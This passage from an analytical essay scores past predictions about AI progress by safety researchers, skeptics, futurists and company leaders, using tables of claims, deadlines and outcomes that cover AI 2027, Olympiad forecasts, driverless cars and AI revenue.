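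Kokotajlo's medians have moved a lot. His 2018 forecasts imply a date of about 2070. He gave 2030 in late 2020, 2029 when he wrote the first story, and 2027 from the end of 2022 until early 2025. After the move to December 2030, the dates came forward again. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that his median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed it down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

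None of these median dates has arrived, so the forecasts can't be scored yet. If AGI arrives in the next few years, his 2018 forecast will have been about forty years too late, a larger error than any he could have made since then by predicting AGI too early.

### Is AI 2027 on schedule?

*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measures the scenario's accuracy as a pace. If something takes a year in reality and six months in the scenario, the pace is 50 percent. The paper, published in February 2026, put the overall pace at about 65 percent. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the paper averaged within each category first. A plain average would have given 75 percent. By August, after dropping some old predictions and adding new data, the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, estimated 70 to 90 percent. At 75 percent, the first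 sixteen months after the scenario's publication covered about twelve months of its story.

The 65 percent average combines very different results. Todd points out that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, 1.7 times as much. The weakest result was for how much AI sped up the companies' own research, which drives the plot. A critic at Second Thoughts noted that, by the forecasters' own estimate in early 2026, this speed-up was only 17 percent of what they had predicted. The average came mostly from benchmark scores and data centres, which are easier to measure and matter less to the story.

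This speed-up is hard to estimate, partly because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. The *AI Prophecy Index* (2025), a website that scores AI forecasts, describes a 2025 trial by METR in which 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right, AI-driven acceleration is now five months ahead of the scenario. But METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, so a better estimate could erase the lead.

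AI Futures Project also lists clear failures in *AI 2027*. The mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", has the Chinese government merging the country's AI research into a single effort, and the group sees no sign that this has happened. Its largest numerical error was to predict that public attention would rise on a survey measure that has shown no progress. It had imagined OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in early 2026 *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put the gap between the top American companies at two months or less. It was closer on the lag between American and Chinese models, which it put at about six months and now estimates at seven.

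The authors graded themselves, but they published unflattering results, and the revenue figure shows that not all their errors were overestimates. A greater limitation is that the disputed part of the scenario has barely begun. The authors wrote in advance that their forecasts through 2026 mostly extended existing trends and that those for later years were much less certain. Collier asked Kokotajlo how far his record should make people believe the rest, and Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

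### Yudkowsky's early predictions

Yudkowsky has been making predictions for longer than Kokotajlo, but fewer of his can be scored. The table lists his main predictions and those of Paul Christiano and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who have also warned of danger from AI.

| Who | Field | Date made | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Futurism | 1999 | Nanotechnology will destroy humanity by default | 2010 | It did not | Too early |
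| Yudkowsky's institute | AI safety | 2001 | It will build AI beyond the human level, probably around 2008 or 2010 | 2020 | It did not | Too early |
| Yudkowsky | AI safety | 2017 | Bet that AI will have wiped out humanity | January 2030 | Not yet due | Unresolved |
| Yudkowsky | AI safety | 2021 | At least a 16% chance of AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | End of 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | Brier score 0.71 or lower |
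| Christiano | AI safety | 2021 | 8% chance of the same | 2025 contest | Gold in July 2025 | Brier score 0.85 |
| Christiano | AI safety | 2021 | 4% chance that AI solves the hardest Olympiad problem | 2025 contest | It did not | Brier score below 0.01 |
| Aschenbrenner | AI research, investing | 2024 | AI will outpace college graduates | 2025 or 2026 | True of exams | Right, on a narrow reading |
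| Aschenbrenner | AI research, investing | 2024 | One big technology company could have $100 billion in yearly AI revenue | Mid-2026 | Two AI companies together reached it in July | Probably too early |
| Aschenbrenner | AI research, investing | 2024 | AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" | End of 2027 | Not yet due | Too vague to score |

In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, collected Yudkowsky's failures in the post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Garfinkel worried that people were adopting Yudkowsky's very high estimates of the danger because they trusted his judgement, and thought they should first check his track record.

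The nanotechnology prediction and the 2001 plan are clear failures. In 2001 Yudkowsky's institute, later renamed MIRI, planned to build a superhuman AI itself, though it called its date for doing so a guess that depended heavily on funding. It also rejected the idea that general intelligence would emerge from adding enough data or computing power, which is close to how companies have made most of their progress since.

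Garfinkel's third example was Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky argued that a small team with a few deep insights might build an AI that improved itself very quickly, perhaps without much computing power. The leading systems have come from big companies running very large data centres, and those companies have stayed close to one another in capability. Garfinkel took this as evidence against Yudkowsky's view.

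Some who replied to Garfinkel objected that a list of failures is weak evidence about a whole record. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the nanotechnology prediction, and he had long asked readers to treat his writing from 2001 and earlier as if someone else had written it. His defenders also argued that the way neural networks learned fits his side of the debate with Hanson better. Hanson thought that AI would need a vast store of knowledge, and he admired Lenat's hand-entered collection of common-sense facts, but neural networks learned such facts from ordinary text. Yudkowsky has argued that events went further against Hanson than Yudkowsky himself had expected.

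Yudkowsky's age at the time is a good reason to discount the two early failures, though they show that he could be very confident and badly wrong about a technology he had thought about a great deal. The 2008 claims deserve more weight because his current view of the danger still draws on them. He was right that a general learning method would beat hand-entered knowledge, but so far he has been wrong about the size of the project needed.

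In 2017, Yudkowsky made a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030. Caplan paid him $100 in advance, since Yudkowsky could not collect if he won. If humanity survives, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

### The Olympiad forecast

In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano expected a fairly smooth process. He thought the world economy would double over a four-year period before it ever doubled in a single year, so people would see powerful AI coming. Yudkowsky expected little visible economic change until an AI became capable enough to take over. He thought smooth trends were a poor guide to when AI would acquire any particular skill.

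Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had trouble finding a question on which they disagreed and that would be settled within a few years. The best they found was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8 percent after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky, without much research, said it was at least 16 percent.

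The gold medals of 2025 favour Yudkowsky over Christiano by a factor of about two, though Yudkowsky had also thought the event unlikely. Christiano had written beforehand that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky that much credit, and that it would raise his own probability of a very sudden transformation from about 30 to 50 percent.

The medal was at best an indirect test of how suddenly AI will transform the world. It showed that AI could gain a skill earlier than a careful person expected, but Google's system had come within a point of gold a year earlier, so it was not evidence of a sudden jump in ability. Christiano separately gave a 4 percent chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the contests. He did well on that forecast, because both companies' systems failed on the last problem in 2025.

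Both men were already worried about AI, so the result doesn't show that proponents forecast better than skeptics. It favours the man who expects less warning.

### Aschenbrenner's essay

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who founded an AI investment firm, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Two attempts to score its claims relied heavily on AI. *How did Leopold do?* (2026) used Anthropic's Claude to check the main claims, and the *AI Prophecy Index* describes its verdicts as AI-assisted.

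Aschenbrenner's claim about college graduates holds for knowledge that exams test. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model scored 94.6 percent in April 2026 on graduate-level science questions where people with doctorates average about 65 percent. Aschenbrenner did not say how else to compare a model with a graduate, and a graduate can still do many jobs that no model can.

The index marks Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast as correct because the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google together bring in more than $270 billion a year. That reading is too loose, since most of the money pays for ordinary computing and storage. Aschenbrenner had asked when a single large technology company would earn $100 billion a year from AI, and he estimated mid-2026 by assuming that revenue would keep doubling every six months. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached that figure in July 2026.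 His estimate was too early for a single company, but far closer than those of forecasters who expected AI revenue to grow slowly.

Like Christiano's warning of a "potential" takeover, "strikingly plausible" can't be proved wrong.

### What company leaders said, and what was true on the day

| Who | Date made | Words | Deadline | What was true then | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | November 2016 | "within five years, deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | November 2021 | Programs matched radiologists on some narrow tasks | Too early |
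| Elon Musk | March 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | AI beat most people on hard exams but failed at many long or practical tasks | Too early |
| Sam Altman | January 2025 | The first agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Programmers used agents heavily, but few other people did | Right about agents, too early about output |
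| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Probably untrue even at Anthropic | Too early |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI may be writing essentially all code in 12 months | March 2026 | Still untrue of most companies | Too early |

Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, added that it might take ten years, and advised people to stop training radiologists. He said this as a machine-learning researcher, more than six years before he left Google and began to warn the public about AI, though critics often cite it against those warnings. Ten years have now passed, and hospitals still train and hire radiologists. The Mayo Clinic employed 55 percent more of them in 2025 than in 2016. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had been referring only to reading images.

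Hinton overestimated what the programs could do. They were good at finding particular things, such as breast tumours, but a radiologist has to notice anything that might be wrong in any kind of scan. He also assumed that a machine that read images better would make the job disappear, although radiologists spend much of their time advising other doctors and carrying out procedures. This second error was about how people would use AI, and he would have made it even if the programs had been as good as he expected.

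Amodei's prediction is harder to judge because he did not say whose code he meant. The blogger jessicata, who collects AI predictions every year, marked it false "in the relevant sense", since a count of all code written anywhere would include any amount of machine-generated filler. Commenters pointed to a separate check that found it untrue even at Anthropic in September 2025. By January 2026 the company was telling *Fortune* that AI wrote 70 to 90 percent of its code. Estimates elsewhere were much lower. The *AI Prophecy Index* puts the share at 27 to 41 percent of production code in early 2026, and Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) cites public estimates of 25 to 30 percent at major companies.

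Amodei was therefore wrong by a few months about what AI could do when its developers used it, and by much more about how quickly other companies would adopt it. Altman's error was mainly about capability. OpenAI released a general-purpose agent in July 2025 that could book a trip, but *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that such agents struggled to win users and that agents in general were still unreliable. Agents for programmers did much better, and Anthropic's Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year by September.

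Musk's prediction was also about capability, and he has repeated it with new dates. According to Keenable, he said in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than people within five years. In 2025 he predicted AI "smarter than any human at anything" that year or "next year for sure". The later deadline is the end of this month. He has also missed several dates he predicted for driverless cars.

Proponents and company leaders have sometimes underestimated adoption. Kokotajlo's 2021 story put the number of people talking to chatbots in 2026 in the hundreds of millions, which was too low, and *AI 2027* badly underestimated what customers would pay. Where they expected adoption too soon, it was mostly by institutions such as chip factories, governments and hospitals. Individuals and software companies took up AI faster than they expected.

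### Late by months or by years

Todd writes that people would have done well to assume whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. Several predictions fit this pattern. Amodei's 90 percent prediction came roughly true at Anthropic after ten months instead of three to six. The AI developer Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and an OpenAI system did so about eight months after that deadline. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tests early that year, though only at a 50 percent success rate.

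Other predictions have not come true, and their delays are still growing. Todd's estimate can only include delays that have ended, so it leaves out the worst cases. It also covers only 18 months of forecasts, a period in which AI improved unusually fast.

Lists of missed predictions have the opposite bias. jessicata found that the predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, but noted that people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to make such predictions. Of the 44 missed predictions that Keenable lists, 42 were too optimistic about AI. People who expect slow progress rarely name a deadline, so that count doesn't measure how often optimists are right.

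In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who was already worried about the danger, made a long-range forecast that still looks reasonable. He wrote that human-level AI was most likely to arrive in 2025, with an average date of 2028. The passing of 2025 does not refute his forecast, just as the end of 2027 will not refute Kokotajlo's. In a remark that jessicata recorded in 2025, Legg still gave a 50 percent chance of AGI in the next three years.

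Todd's rule also allows much longer delays for more distant predictions. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that this forecast will be clearly false by the middle of 2027. If events take three times as long as forecast, a prediction made six months ahead is one year late, while Anthropic's, made almost two years ahead, would be nearly four years late.

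## The record of people who doubted that progress would continue

Skeptics of AI progress have made at least three different claims. Some say current methods cannot do a particular thing, some say progress is about to stall, and others say AI will change the economy slowly however capable it becomes. Each claim needs its own score, because a person can be badly wrong about what models can do and still be right about the economy. Company leaders often promised advances too soon, which seems to favour the skeptics, but this does not show that all three claims were right.

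### Brooks and driverless cars

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, has probably kept the most careful record of any skeptic. On January 1, 2018, he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space flight, and promised to review it every New Year's Day until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that the list had held up "pretty well" and that he had been a little too optimistic overall.

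The form of Brooks's predictions helps his score. In most of them, he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so he is still right if it happens decades later or never. He also gave some events a latest date, which is riskier. For example, he expected sub-orbital tourist flights to take off more than once a week by 2026, and they do not.

Brooks was right to doubt the car industry's predictions about self-driving cars. He tracks 20 that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true.

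Elon Musk kept making such promises. At a Tesla event in April 2019, he said he expected more than a million Teslas to have self-driving technology ready by mid-2020 (Fortune, 2019). The Independent quotes him predicting over a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure". Tesla started a test service in June 2025 with 10 or 12 cars, according to Sentinel Colorado. By December 2026 it had just over 1,300, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

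| Who | Date made | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | None | Too early |
| Musk | April 2025 | Millions of Teslas driving fully autonomously | End of 2026 | Just over 1,300 robotaxis in December | Almost certainly too early |
| Brooks | January 2018 | Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | Not before 2025 | Waymo reached its tenth market in early 2026 | Right |
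| Brooks | January 2018 | Driverless taxis that stop anywhere in part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo offered this in San Francisco by 2024 | Too late (disputed) |
| Brooks | January 2018 | Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo was in 14 cities in September 2026 | Unresolved, probably right |
| Brooks | January 2026 | Tesla is years from deploying a taxi without a steering wheel | None | Such cars were operating in two cities by December 2026 | Too late |

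Brooks disputes his largest miss, though he accepts that the San Francisco service of Waymo, Google's sister company, looks and feels like the one he had ruled out until 2032. He argues that in 2018 people took "driverless" to mean that no human would help, whereas Waymo has remote staff who advise its cars when they get stuck. Brooks wrote that outsiders believed such help came every few miles.

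California's figures suggest that help is much rarer. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 remote-assistance stops there between July and September 2026, or about one for every 25 rides and one every 200 miles. The count may leave out quick questions that staff answer while a car is moving. The cars do depend on this help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested it at dark traffic lights that staff could not keep up, and stopped Waymos blocked junctions. Still, staff who step in this rarely are not driving the cars, and a passenger in 2024 would have called the service driverless.

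Brooks has since relaxed his definition for a different prediction. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) says he will count services with remote help towards the 50 cities, which he still expects no earlier than 2028. The looser definition is unlikely to make that prediction wrong, because Waymo would have to grow from 14 cities in September (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) to 50 by the end of 2027. If Brooks applied the same definition to his 2032 prediction, he would have to mark it wrong by eight years.

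Brooks was probably also wrong to dismiss Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox mattered in the United States and that Tesla was not on a path to a real service. In one week that October, Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin with no safety monitor on board. Musk said the race with Waymo "was never a real contest", but *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) points out that Musk was comparing Tesla's best week with Waymo's spring average in a single city. Nationally, Waymo was driving about seven times as far, so Musk was wrong about who was ahead.

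Waymo grew faster than one would have expected from a list of failed promises. Waymo (2026) says it provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported that it was providing 500,000 paid rides a week in spring 2026.

### Brooks on robots and language models

Brooks did well on robots that handle objects or move around homes. In 2018 he predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered house with steps before 2026. He also predicted that no robot would be shown carrying a parcel from a van to inside the front door before 2025. By mid-2026 he had seen neither, and he now thinks the dates he gave for such robots going on sale may be too early. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 did worse on this subject, since they expected robots to be folding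 laundry by 2022.

Brooks's record on language models is weaker than he makes it sound. His 2018 list predicted that people would agree on the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027, and that someone had already published papers on it. Brooks counts ChatGPT as that next big thing. The paper behind its design came out in 2017, so he got the timing right, but he admits he had no idea the next big thing would be language models.

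But language models are a form of deep learning. Brooks explains in the same scorecard that they are built from the same kind of network with many more layers. He can fairly be credited with predicting when the next wave of excitement would come, but he wrongly expected it to come from something that would take over from deep learning, when it came from a much larger version of deep learning.

### "Never going to learn this"

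Yann LeCun made one of the most specific claims about what language models could not do. In a podcast interview in January 2022, he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows the object will move too, he said, but no text explains it, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. GPT-4, released in March 2023, answered such questions easily, as Leopold Aschenbrenner later pointed out.

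LeCun also had a mathematical argument, which he presented in talks in 2023. A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. Suppose each has a probability e of taking the answer somewhere it cannot recover from. The probability that an answer of n words is still right is then:

P(right) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e, the chance of an error at each word, is 0.1 percent, an answer of 1,000 words has a 37 percent chance of being right, and one of 10,000 words has about one chance in 22,000. By this argument, long pieces of reasoning would almost always be wrong.

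The formula is correct, but it assumes that a model can never correct a mistake. If a model catches and fixes 99 percent of its errors, e falls to 0.001 percent and the 10,000-word answer has a 90 percent chance of being right. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, learned in training to review its own reasoning and generally did better the longer it worked. Williams cites estimates that the time horizon of leading models, at a 50 percent success rate, has doubled every three to four months since 2024. LeCun was right that uncorrected errors would make models fail at long tasks, but he overestimated how hard those errors would be to correct.

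The linguist Noam Chomsky made a similar mistake about AI's ability to interpret language. In March 2023 he and two co-authors wrote in the *New York Times* that programs like ChatGPT might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John would not talk to anyone. Readers tried the sentence, as the three writers could have done before publishing, and reported that ChatGPT gave the ordinary meaning, that John is too stubborn for other people to talk to.

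Skeptics often reply that they were talking about understanding, and that a correct answer does not prove a model understands. LeCun's version of this reply resembles Dreyfus's old argument that understanding requires a body. The psychologist Steven Pinker defends giving models new tests once they pass the old ones. He argues that scientists always need more sensitive instruments as they learn more about a phenomenon, and that keeping one benchmark forever makes no sense.

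This is reasonable if the new test could also prove the skeptic wrong. One such test changes a question so that a memorised answer no longer works. In October 2024 researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems, and the scores of the models they tested fell by up to 65 percent, which supported the skeptics. Models' results on the July 2025 Mathematical Olympiad supported the other side, because the problems were new and the models could not have memorised the proofs.

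Chomsky's article also made the testable claim that these programs learn human languages and humanly impossible ones with equal ease. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small language models on English and on scrambled versions of it, including some with grammatical rules that depended on counting words, which no human language has. The models learned real English more efficiently. That doesn't show that they understand it, but it counts against one of the main differences Chomsky saw between them and people. If a skeptic says that models lack a kind of understanding that no behaviour could reveal, the claim makes no prediction and can't be scored.

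### Marcus and the wall

Gary Marcus is best known for saying that progress would stall. His essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus on March 10, 2022, opened with Geoffrey Hinton's failed prediction about radiologists and suggested that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns. The title was wrong as a forecast of the next few years. Minerva's large gain on the MATH benchmark came less than four months later, and GPT-4 was released within about a year of the essay.

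Marcus has since told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling (using bigger models and more data) would not lead to AGI. That claim is unresolved. Companies have also added methods beyond scaling. Marcus had recommended combining neural networks with older, rule-based programs, and programs of that kind checked several of the mathematical proofs of 2026, which gives his recommendation some support. But the OpenAI model that won Olympiad gold in 2025 used no tools.

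Unlike many skeptics, Marcus publishes predictions every year and reviews them. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) judged all seven of his predictions for 2024 "pretty much right on the money", with a possible exception for OpenAI's o3 model, though a stricter grader would count about three as correct.

| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4 | Simon Willison counted 18 organisations with models ranked above the original GPT-4 | Too low |
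| No massive advance, and no GPT-5 or a disappointing one | No GPT-5, but o1 came out and OpenAI announced o3 | Disputed |
| Price wars | Prices fell steeply | Right |
| Very little lasting advantage for any company | Several companies caught up with OpenAI | Right |
| No robust solution to hallucinations (made-up facts) | Models still made things up | Right |
| Modest lasting adoption by companies | "Modest" could mean many things | Too vague to score |
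| Modest profits, split seven to ten ways | Leading developers lost money, OpenAI about $5 billion | Wrong |

Like Kurzweil, he graded his own predictions generously, though his list was shorter. His errors were not all in the same direction, since he underestimated how many good models there would be and overestimated profits.

Marcus did better on his first predictions for 2025. He predicted with high confidence that there would be no AGI that year, contrary to Musk's forecast. He also predicted that no system would solve more than four of the ten tasks he had agreed on with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. jessicata marked the second prediction correct and thought AI could perhaps manage the reading-comprehension task. A reader suggested that Claude Opus 4.5 could probably write a bug-free program of more than 10,000 lines, which was another of the tasks.

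Those ten tasks come from a bet that runs to the end of 2027. If AI can do at least eight of them by then, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, the bet favors Brundage only if AI has more than a 91 percent chance of succeeding (20,000 ÷ 22,000). Marcus could sensibly take the bet while thinking he would probably lose, so winning it would be only weak evidence that he forecasts well. The tasks range from translating published proofs into a computer-checkable form, which AI now does routinely, to writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. In 2022 Marcus also offered Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by 2029, and Musk did not take it.

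The clearest recent miss was Marcus's dismissal of Eric Schmidt's forecast for mathematics as "pure fantasy". In July 2025 Schmidt had said that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" were likely within a year, and world-class AI programmers within one or two. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came about fourteen months later. Judged strictly, Schmidt's forecast was about two months too early, but Marcus was much further off because he had treated the idea as absurd.

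Much of what Marcus says about unreliability has held up. In early 2024 he predicted that the trouble OpenAI's video generator Sora had with basic physics would not go away soon, and at the end of the year he correctly reported that it hadn't. He told Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, that AI agents performed poorly in 2025 because of their underlying technology. Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* describes OpenAI's agent spending fourteen minutes trying to pick a value from a drop-down menu. But Marcus was wrong to assume that a system with such failures could not also do outstanding work. The same companies' models won Olympiad medals in the summer of 2025.

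### Zitron on the AI business

Ed Zitron writes mostly about money, so his claims test a different kind of skepticism. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu compared Zitron's predictions with what happened. Luu also looked at the reasoning, because a prediction can be right despite a bad argument or wrong despite a good one.

Luu lists several possible biases. Luu owns AI companies only through index funds and some early-stage investments, doesn't work for an AI company, and once failed a phone interview at one. Luu has also said for years that people underestimate how many jobs AI could displace, so Luu and the skeptic disagree on at least one question. However, Luu had also graded Kurzweil and other futurists severely in 2022, so Luu isn't severe only with skeptics.

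Luu discusses one example at length, a talk from November 2024 in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company." Zitron also said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow, so they were forcing AI into their products out of desperation.

| Company | Revenue growth, 2024 | Revenue growth, 2025 | Revenue growth, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | 22% | 30% |
| Alphabet (Google) | 14% | 15% | 23% |
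| Microsoft | 15% | 17% | 18% |

Operating profits rose at all three companies too. "Dying" has no deadline, so on its own it is too vague to score, and Luu concedes that somebody could say Meta hasn't died yet. Zitron's claim that the companies could not grow was already false when he made it. He relied on an outside firm's estimate of Facebook's users as evidence of Meta's decline, although Meta's own figures showed no sustained fall.

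According to a blog post about Luu's work, *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, Luu found one wrong prediction after another. This is a poor record, but the predictions were mostly about companies' finances, so it is little evidence of whether Marcus or LeCun understands neural networks. Fast-growing revenue also does not refute Zitron's complaint that AI costs too much to run, because a company can sell a great deal and still lose money.

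### Skeptics of speed

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI is improving quickly, but their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI's effects on the economy and society will take decades. A new method first has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity because they had to be laid out differently. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety rules and the need for testing to slow adoption most where mistakes could cause serious harm, such as in hospitals.

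The economic figures fit this view so far. American output grew by between 2 and 3 percent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, about its usual rate, and unemployment was below 5 percent at the end of 2025. Some of the growth came from building data centres, which is spending on AI rather than work done by AI. In October 2026 Todd still saw no large effect on output or employment.

However, Todd and most proponents of near-term AI risk expected the same. Matthew Barnett, who works on automating labour with AI, predicted in 2025 that American growth would not exceed 15 percent in any year to 2029, yet thought that the *AI 2027* scenario would look roughly correct until around then. A quiet economy in 2026 therefore doesn't show who is right, and counts only against people who promised big changes by now, such as the company leaders who expected agents to transform offices in 2025.

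AI companies' sales are harder to reconcile with slow adoption. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualized revenue in July 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT came out. That is about a third of one percent of American output, so even extremely fast adoption can be too small to show up in national statistics. If the revenue keeps multiplying, it will soon be large enough to show up.

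Ege Erdil takes this kind of growth seriously, despite his long timelines. In 2025 he wrote that extending the growth in AI revenue would imply full automation of remote work within ten years, but he gave that only about a 30 percent chance because he expected growth to slow. The extrapolation has since become more striking. The world's workers earn at least $50 trillion a year, and if the two companies' revenue tripled every year from July 2026, it would pass $50 trillion in under six years. Erdil's forecast depends on when this growth slows, as it eventually must.

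Erdil has stayed fairly skeptical. In "AI researchers debate what we should do next", a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, he gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent. Neither forecast can be scored yet.

### Chollet and Patel change their minds

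In 2019 François Chollet, who created a widely used deep-learning toolkit while at Google, designed ARC, a test that he thought memorisation could not beat. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5 percent in 2024. In June 2024 Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because excitement about language models had drawn people away from other ideas.

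That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent, and 88 percent when it used far more computing power. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and said that o3 could adapt to unfamiliar tasks in a way no earlier GPT model could. In 2025 he said he had shortened his timeline for AGI from about ten years to five. But he kept part of his earlier position. He thought o3 succeeded because it searched through possible solutions, which he had long said AI would need to do, and he published a harder version of the test on which o3 scored only a few percent. He also suggested in 2025 that the AI bubble would burst in 2026, a year with less than four weeks left.

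Patel has changed his mind in both directions. In June 2025 he wrote that he had become less confident that AGI was close, mainly because models could not learn on the job the way a new employee does. A model might do a task fairly well the first time, but it would not get better with months of feedback. He gave 2028 as his median date for an AI that could do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts by email.

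In November 2026, Patel wrote in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, the subject on which Marcus had dismissed Schmidt's forecast.

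## Whether a forecaster's field predicts accuracy

In these cases, a forecaster's field did not reliably predict accuracy. Eric Schmidt, a former company head, was nearly right about AI and mathematics, while Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, was badly wrong. Yann LeCun, who has spent his career in machine learning, was as wrong as Marcus about language models. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, was mostly right about robots, but his forecast for Waymo was years too late.

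The table below gives each community's usual error and the kind of evidence for it. "Picked statements" are predictions that somebody remembered or collected, which may not be typical of the field.

| Community | Period | Kind of question | Usual error | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early AI researchers | 1957–1972 | Human-level AI, chess | Too early, though the largest group in a 1972 poll was right | Weak: picked statements, one poll |
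| Philosophers and cognitive scientists | 1965–2023 | What machines cannot do | Too late | Weak: picked statements |
| Futurists | 1990–2019 | Chess, gadgets, robots | Right on chess, too early on the rest | Moderate: long lists, mostly Kurzweil's |
| Roboticists | 1988–2026 | Robots, driverless cars | Moravec too early, Brooks mostly right | Weak: two people |
| Machine-learning researchers | 2016–2024 | Dates for particular tasks | Too early on handling objects, too late on writing and mathematics | Fairly strong: repeated surveys |
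| Superforecasters | 2022 | Benchmarks, Olympiad gold | Far too low | Moderate: tournament, four related questions |
| Domain experts | 2022 | The same questions | Too low, but by less | Moderate: the same tournament |
| Four professions on the LEAP panel | 2025–2026 | Benchmarks, AI use at work | Too low, with little difference between professions | Moderate: panel, few questions resolved |
| Safety researchers | 1999–2026 | Capabilities, extinction | Early predictions too early, later ones mixed | Weak: picked statements, two scenarios |
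| AI company leaders | 2019–2026 | Capability and adoption | Too early | Weak: picked statements |
| Critics of the AI industry | 2022–2026 | Stalling progress or sales | Expected too little | Weak: picked statements |
| Economists | 2025–2026 | Growth and jobs | Mostly not yet due | Survey, little to score |

Nearly all the tournaments and surveys are recent. The older evidence consists almost entirely of hand-picked statements, so a comparison of the 1970s with the 2020s is also a comparison of two ways of collecting predictions.

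### Too early before 2010, too low after 2020

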